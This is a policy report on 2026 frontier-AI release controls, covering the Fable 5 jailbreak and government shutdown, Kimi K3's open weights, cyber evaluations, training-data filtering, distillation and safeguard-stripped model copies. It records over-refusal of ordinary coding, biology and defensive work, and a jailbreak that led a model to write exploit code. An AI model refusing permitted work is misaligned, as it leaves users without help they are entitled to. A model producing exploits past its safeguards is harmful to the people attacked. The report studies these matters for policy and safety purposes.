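A request often doesn't reveal why somebody is making it. A security team and a criminal may both want to know the flaws in the same program, so much of this work is "dual use", meaning that it can serve defence or attack. Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four classes of request:

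| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code to exploit a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
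| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Under this policy, which it calls a safety margin, a request has to look clearly safe to be allowed. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find the refusals frustrating.

A wide margin blocks a lot of harmless work because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and blocks 1 per cent of the harmless requests, or 999. With a wide margin, it catches 99 but blocks 5 per cent of the harmless requests, or 4,995. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests and about 4,000 more harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises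 whenever a filter looks for something rare.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution. A narrow but harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a range of them. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had warned at launch that it could not make the model immune to jailbreaks.

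### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

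The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts may be true. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, so he evidently disputed the need for a withdrawal.

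The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone.

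American citizens lost Fable 5, although the order did not forbid them to use it, because a host can exclude only the people it can identify. The same limitation helps to explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Its users were organisations that Anthropic had vetted and the government could check by name. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access a little later.

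### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. It says that many less capable models could find them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited the single flaw, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could download Kimi K2.7 and run it themselves.

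These are Anthropic's own results, and the company badly wanted its product back. It also understated the bypass in one respect. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added the exploit code but still called all of it routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic's own classification puts writing exploits in the high-risk class, which Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. The safeguard had failed at something it was meant to do, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

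Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is little guide to how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Attackers can also try again. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic might notice that many attempts, because it looks for patterns of misuse and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

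The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm figure to compare with the 99 per cent, so outsiders can't judge how much ordinary work the improvement disrupts. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about code, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints are harder to explain, because the classifier Anthropic described was for cybersecurity.

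Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in the department that issued the order thought well of the safeguards that had prompted it. But the account comes from Anthropic, and the quoted phrase doesn't show what CAISI tested or how often its testers got past the safeguards. Lutnick was less specific, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

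### A scale for failed safeguards

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from 0 (no practical concern) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria to get its level. The last column applies the criteria to what people involved have said about Amazon's finding.

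| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably above zero, because it found several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear |
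| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low, if only Amazon and those it told knew of it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding is at level 0, because any finding that scores zero for capability gain is placed there. Sacks, however, claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. If he was right, the capability gain was large and the level would depend on the other three criteria. One of these, discoverability, is also in dispute. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

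The scale cannot settle this dispute, but it raises a question that a neutral party could test, which is whether other available models can do the same thing. Four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick nearly the same question on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had evaluated every model, including open-weight models, by the same standard.

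Because assessors compare a jailbreak with existing tools, its score can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. Today the same answer would score zero, since ordinary scanners detect the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it also means that each stronger open-weight model lowers the score of some jailbreaks of hosted models, because attackers can do more without a jailbreak.

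A greater weakness is that the scale starts from what a jailbreak has produced so far. Amazon's researchers reported what they obtained in their tests, which may not be the most the technique could achieve. An official who had just seen exploit code might reasonably have worried that more persistent attackers would get further. The draft lets assessors raise a score if they think it understates the risk, but never lower it. That helps, but it brings back some of the judgement the scale was supposed to replace. Anthropic says its later review found no sign of the abilities unique to Mythos. Officials did not have that review on the afternoon of 12 June, which is the best argument for a short suspension while someone checked.

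### The government's reasons and its critics

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not give the facts behind this claim. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks said the government had issued it reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

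Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. It objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a pause of a few days, particularly when the company had kept the less restricted version from the public because it knew how powerful the model was.

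Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter had nearly 150 signatures within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools from the people who repair software. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now be less open with the government about their models.

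Some critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same risk. That would justify singling out Anthropic if Amazon's researchers had unlocked abilities that only Mythos has, but Anthropic's tests suggest that they had not. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government could end the speculation by publishing the threat it saw and the steps that would remove it.

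### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first making a public rule. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one to stop access to an AI model already on sale to the public.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might end up with the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using a rule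 about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

Lawyers have a more basic doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

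One of the government's two possible replies is that a foreign laboratory with access could eventually obtain some of the technology by distillation. The law review responds by comparing this to ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export.

The other reply is that the model's answers may be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this argument seriously and considers the order's legal framework at least plausible. However, the argument would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. To justify the broader ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not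 block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

Export law fits model weights better than it fits access to a model, because anyone who receives the weights has received the technology. Fable 5's weights never left the computers that ran it for customers, so controlling only the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any users. The critics have the better argument about access, but the courts may never decide the question, because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the first customer sued.

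### What the shutdown cost users

That customer was Legion LegalTech, a small American company that sells litigation software and has employees in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a plaintiff, it may have exaggerated its losses, but any business that had built Fable 5 into a product had to find a substitute that Friday evening.

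Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, which must have made the withdrawal less disruptive for many, but switching still took work. Companies had to search their systems for anything that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including aliases and automatic fallbacks, as Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised. Companies that automatically adopted the newest model were particularly exposed, since they might have been relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

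Users outside the United States had no say in the decision or in electing the government that made it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. Several European politicians called for models that their own countries could run. Here a government set the rules of access, as Shevlane had suggested, but foreign users now depended on Washington as well as Anthropic.

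The withdrawal was nonetheless an effective means of control. Anthropic cut off every customer in an evening, whereas Tesla's Autopilot remedy had not reached every car after two years. Anthropic also restored the model less than three weeks later, without customers having to install anything. The restored product refused more requests because of the new classifier, so customers who had tested their software on the June version had reason to test it again.

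### Release rules after the order

The changes that followed were mostly promises and informal requests, and few of them bound anyone but Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to DW, he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

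Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary, industry-wide scheme under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme soon looked less voluntary. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, and it released the model more widely in July.

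Earlier access might not have prevented the June shutdown. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Amazon still found its bypass within days. Anthropic has therefore made it easier to report jailbreaks after release. Anyone can now submit one for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but notes that the programme doesn't pay for reports and covers only cybersecurity.

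Other developers cannot tell from any of this what would cause the government to shut down their models. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every company would know in advance which models it covered. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to set the standards and the procedure. A law could also require officials to give their evidence and a deadline for reviewing it. That would have allowed a quick suspension in June without leaving customers to guess how long it would last.

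## Publishing a model's weights: Kimi K3, July 2026

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers had no copy of the model to run themselves. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that customers could keep. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model from 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Before 27 July, Moonshot could restrict, change or withdraw K3 for everyone, but since then it has been able to do so only on its own servers.

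### Eleven days as a hosted model

Moonshot AI announced K3 in *Kimi K3* (2026), offering the model through its website, apps and API and promising to release the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was still weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moonshot soon had to restrict access. Three days after the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it had published the weights, it could no longer limit everyone's access in this way, and it lost other means of control too:

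| Means of control | 16 to 26 July | From 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a user | Moonshot could block anyone | Each host can block its own users, but nobody can block the owner of a private copy |
| Monitoring use | Every request passed through Moonshot's service | Each host can see only its own traffic |
| Correcting a fault | Moonshot could change K3 for everyone | Moonshot can publish a new version, which others may ignore |
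| Withdrawing the model | Moonshot could switch it off | Moonshot can stop offering the download, but existing copies still work |

Moonshot still hosts K3, but someone it blocks can now go to another host. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most charged the same as Moonshot.

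K3's size limits who can run it. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection could download in about three and a half hours. But just holding the weights in memory would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting service, and governments can identify and regulate the large ones. The hardware requirement is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a much smaller one for a criminal group that can afford to rent the chips.

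Moonshot also kept some legal control. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the licence allows people to download K3, change it and run it themselves. However, a company that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. The licence for the previous generation, K2, only required very successful products to display the model's name. The new clause seems designed mainly to protect Moonshot's income, though the company could also use these agreements to require safeguards. The agreements would not constrain anyone willing to ignore the licence.

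Publishing the weights also made known faults harder to manage. Moonshot warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it runs into small problems or unclear instructions, and advised developers to write explicit limits into the system prompt. Moonshot can add those limits in its own apps, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to know about the warning and act on it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

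While K3 was available only as a hosted model, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's CAISI tested how well it could attack computer systems. They published their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for such work, averaged 11.

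K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. But the simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route existed. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

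Another test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. All 41 tasks concern V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any task. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

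K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full capabilities, so the scores do not measure what an ordinary customer could get from each model. The public version of Fable 5 is supposed to refuse to write exploits. A customer without special access might therefore have got more help with an attack from K3, even though it was less capable.

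### What a hosted test can show about the published files

The results apply to the published weights only if Moonshot published the same model it had been hosting. Testers can check this by running the weights themselves, which they cannot do with a model like GPT-5.

Even if the hosted and published models are identical, a test of the hosted one sets only a lower bound on what people can do with the published one, because they can fine-tune it on examples of successful attacks, give it better tools or let it work for longer. A low score is therefore reassuring only if further training would not raise it much, and the institutes did not test whether it would.

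Refusals are an even weaker guide, because anyone with the weights can train them away. If K3 had refused every harmful request, this would have shown only that Moonshot's own service was fairly safe. K3 did not refuse, so a downloader had little to remove, and the finding about safeguards also applies fairly well to the published weights. But until 27 July, Moonshot could still have added a classifier or closed the accounts of people who were attacking real networks.

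The assessment was also narrow. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not examine whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Taking the danger out of the training data

A developer that plans to publish weights has to put any lasting safeguard into the model itself, because users can leave out a separate content filter. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, UK AISI researchers still consider such filters useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products. They rate two other methods among the most important, though they describe these ratings as best guesses: choosing the training data carefully, and giving auditors full access to the model before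 release.

Developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants to add the missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it, whereas a model taught to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. In one version of the filter, they used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

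The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text and were no worse at unrelated tasks. UK AISI says filtering can be over ten times as effective against this kind of attack as defences that train a finished model to resist harmful changes. An attacker can undo current versions of those defences in minutes with a few dozen examples.

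The experiment is good evidence that filtering works for knowledge that appears in a limited set of documents. But the models were far smaller than K3, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Defences built into published models have since generally made harmful abilities harder, but not impossible, to restore.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: the same idea applied to hacking

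Moonshot tried filtering on K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it began hosting in October 2026. It had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

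Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without the filtering. For each task, it gave both models the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and up to three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the published model still solved 81 per cent. These are Moonshot's own figures, and nobody had independently verified them when it announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

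Filtering probably achieved so little here for two reasons. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already learned from its original training data, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models never saw the removed text. Hacking is also much closer to ordinary programming than weapons biology is to most other subjects. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a large program already has most of the skill needed to exploit it, so a developer may not be able to remove the harmful part without making the model worse at its main job.

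K3.1 Pro is considerably better at hacking than K3 despite the filtering. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own table, compared with 83 to 100 for three leading closed models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3's 32 per cent came from a different test set-up, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to suggest that filtering kept the new model's ability close to K3's.

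### Testing the worst case and releasing in stages

Because people who download a model can retrain it, a developer should find out before publishing the weights what a retrained version could do. Auditors fine-tune the model to be as harmful as they can make it, then test the result. They need the weights to do this, which is why UK AISI emphasizes full access so strongly.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make it by training a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. This kind of test is far more informative than counting how often the original model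 refuses harmful questions. It can still underestimate the danger, because outsiders will have years to look for better training methods and may find them.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected testers, then as a hosted service and finally as weights. It can watch for misuse at each stage and stop before releasing the weights. Moonshot's eleven days of hosting followed this pattern, but the company announced the weights' release date on the first day. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), the page reserved for the files, displayed a countdown. Moonshot could still delay the release, but a fixed date and impatient customers make a delay harder to justify. Moonshot followed a similar schedule for K3.1 Pro, opening its API on 23 October and publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

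Misuse that takes weeks to plan or discover would probably not be found in such a short period. A longer hosted stage would help more if the developer decided beforehand which findings would make it postpone publication.

### Copying abilities by distillation

Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, some of the model's abilities can be transferred to an open model through distillation. The developer of the open "student" model sends many questions to the stronger "teacher" model, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest, so that it learns to imitate how the teacher solves problems.

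Training a student model on a teacher model's output works best when the output includes the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 35, the student learns that both are reasonable, which it could not learn from a single answer containing the first word. Companies that host models often return only text, so the student's developer needs more examples. Asking the teacher millions of questions may still cost far less than the research that produced it.

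Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would help explain why such activity can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Outsiders cannot check the allegation because the evidence is in Anthropic's records.

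K3 also led Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when Moonshot launched K3. That left Moonshot little time to collect the model's answers and train on them, although fine-tuning is much quicker than training a model from scratch.

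K3 did well on popular benchmarks but was much weaker than the leading models at hacking and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that this unevenness could be a sign of distillation. A model trained on another model's outputs would learn little about hacking if the other model refused hacking requests. But Moonshot's K3.1 Pro became better at hacking as its training continued, so a simpler explanation may be that K3 had less of that training. The commentator thezvi's *On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled", which is plausible but hard to prove from test scores.

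Many American supporters of open models now regard distillation as legitimate, according to The Decoder. Whatever its legal status, distillation weakens the protection that hosting offers. The provider can limit the number of requests, look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and hide the model's reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and every useful answer the provider sells could still be used to train someone else's model. A model trained on those answers may lack the original's safeguards, and its developer can publish the weights.

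### How far behind are open models?

Defenders can use the time between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability to repair software flaws. If a hosted model can find serious flaws, its provider can give vetted security teams access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Even a slow organisation may finish its repairs if the open model arrives a year later, but many organisations will not if it arrives after three months.

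The lag seems to have shortened. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For K3, thezvi estimates at least four months, with a best guess of six.

These estimates differ partly because a model can be close to the leaders in one field and far behind in another. K3 was near the best closed models on ordinary coding tests but well behind them at exploiting software flaws. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of open models if their developers trained them with those tests in mind.

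An open model can trail closed models by fewer months than before and still be just as far behind in ability. If closed models are improving twice as fast as before, an open model that is six months behind today is as far behind in ability as one that was a year behind earlier. The lag in months still matters to defenders, because replacing old software takes as long as it did before.

### Arguments for and against publication

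UK AISI, which studies the dangers of open-weight models, also calls them essential to open research and innovation. Outsiders can examine them in ways that companies do not allow with models they host, and customers depend less on a few large companies. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had just shown the risk of that dependence. An order from Washington would not have cut off a British hospital that ran K3 on its own computers. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open models.

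Open models can also help defenders whose requests hosted models refuse. The Decoder reports that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems that month, closed models refused to help, and it used open-weight ones instead. Filters that block dual-use requests can cause such refusals. Moonshot adds that owners of old software, which rarely gets a security review, could use an open model to inspect it without sending the code to anyone else.

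Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, which is a better objection than the very broad claims opponents sometimes make. A developer that publishes too soon cannot correct the mistake, and the people harmed by it may have had no part in the decision. Waiting too long loses some months of benefit, but the developer can still publish afterward. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models, made one of the broader claims when he warned that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

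Supporters reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that a study of this risk should compare an open model with closed models and existing technology such as web search, and consider how well society can defend itself. Showing that an open model can answer a harmful question isn't enough if a search engine answers it too.

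By this standard, the case for publishing K3 was reasonable with respect to hacking. GLM-5.2 was already public, and K3 was better at hacking but not dramatically better. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any ExploitBench task. The case would be stronger if testers had first tried fine-tuning K3 to bring out more of its ability.

Moonshot says that it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the companies that sell those models use filters and can close a customer's account, so an attacker may be unable to get from them what K3.1 Pro would provide freely. A fair measure of marginal risk would compare what the open model can do after hostile fine-tuning with what an unvetted person can get from the closed ones.

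Comparison with other open models has its own weakness, because small increases in ability can add up to a large one. In Moonshot's test of exploit writing, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent, above K3.1 Pro's 81. If that model's weights are public too, K3.1 Pro adds little by this measure. The next developer can then say the same about a slightly stronger model. The FDA deals with a similar problem in medical devices by asking makers to compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version. A developer of open models could likewise decide in advance not to publish any model above a fixed level of harmful ability, whatever its competitors have released. Moonshot's principle sets no such limit, because the level of ability it allows rises with each new generation of closed models.

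## Altered copies of open models and the sites that host them

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards. Many people who do this then put the altered copy online, where others can download it without any technical skill. The original developer cannot recall these copies, so any remaining control lies with the sites that host the files, the companies that run models for others, and governments.

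### Counting the copies

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing altered models. It listed about 600 models under the most common label for such copies in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July under three such labels. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 3.27 million public model repositories (pages that hold a model's files) on the site in November.

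The Financial Times reported that people had downloaded altered models 13 million times, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The figure covers only the 3,500 or so models made with one tool for removing safeguards, and it comes from the tool's developer, who has an obvious interest in showing that it is popular. Still, the figure is not implausible, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a journal article, tracked 43.1 million downloads from 8,608 repositories up to September 2025.

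The journal article's count of repositories is higher than the one Stokel-Walker reported ten months later because its search covered many more terms, including "roleplay". Some of the models it included may have kept most of their safeguards. The counts therefore don't form a single series, although the tenfold rise under one label is hard to explain without real growth.

All of these figures include duplicates. More than half of the models in the 2025 count were in a format designed for home computers, and people often repackage one altered model in several sizes. One account held 1,593 of the repositories. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since someone who rents computers by the hour may download the same file each time, and others may never open it. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the altered models combined.

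The counts also miss copies. Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. Some uploaders use names that don't reveal the alteration, some use other sites, and some people never share their copy. A criminal group has little reason to publish a model it has altered for its own use, so private copies may include the most dangerous ones.

The figures show that altered models have become easy to get, but evidence of their misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, but that figure covers AI in general, not altered models specifically.

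### Testing whether they refuse

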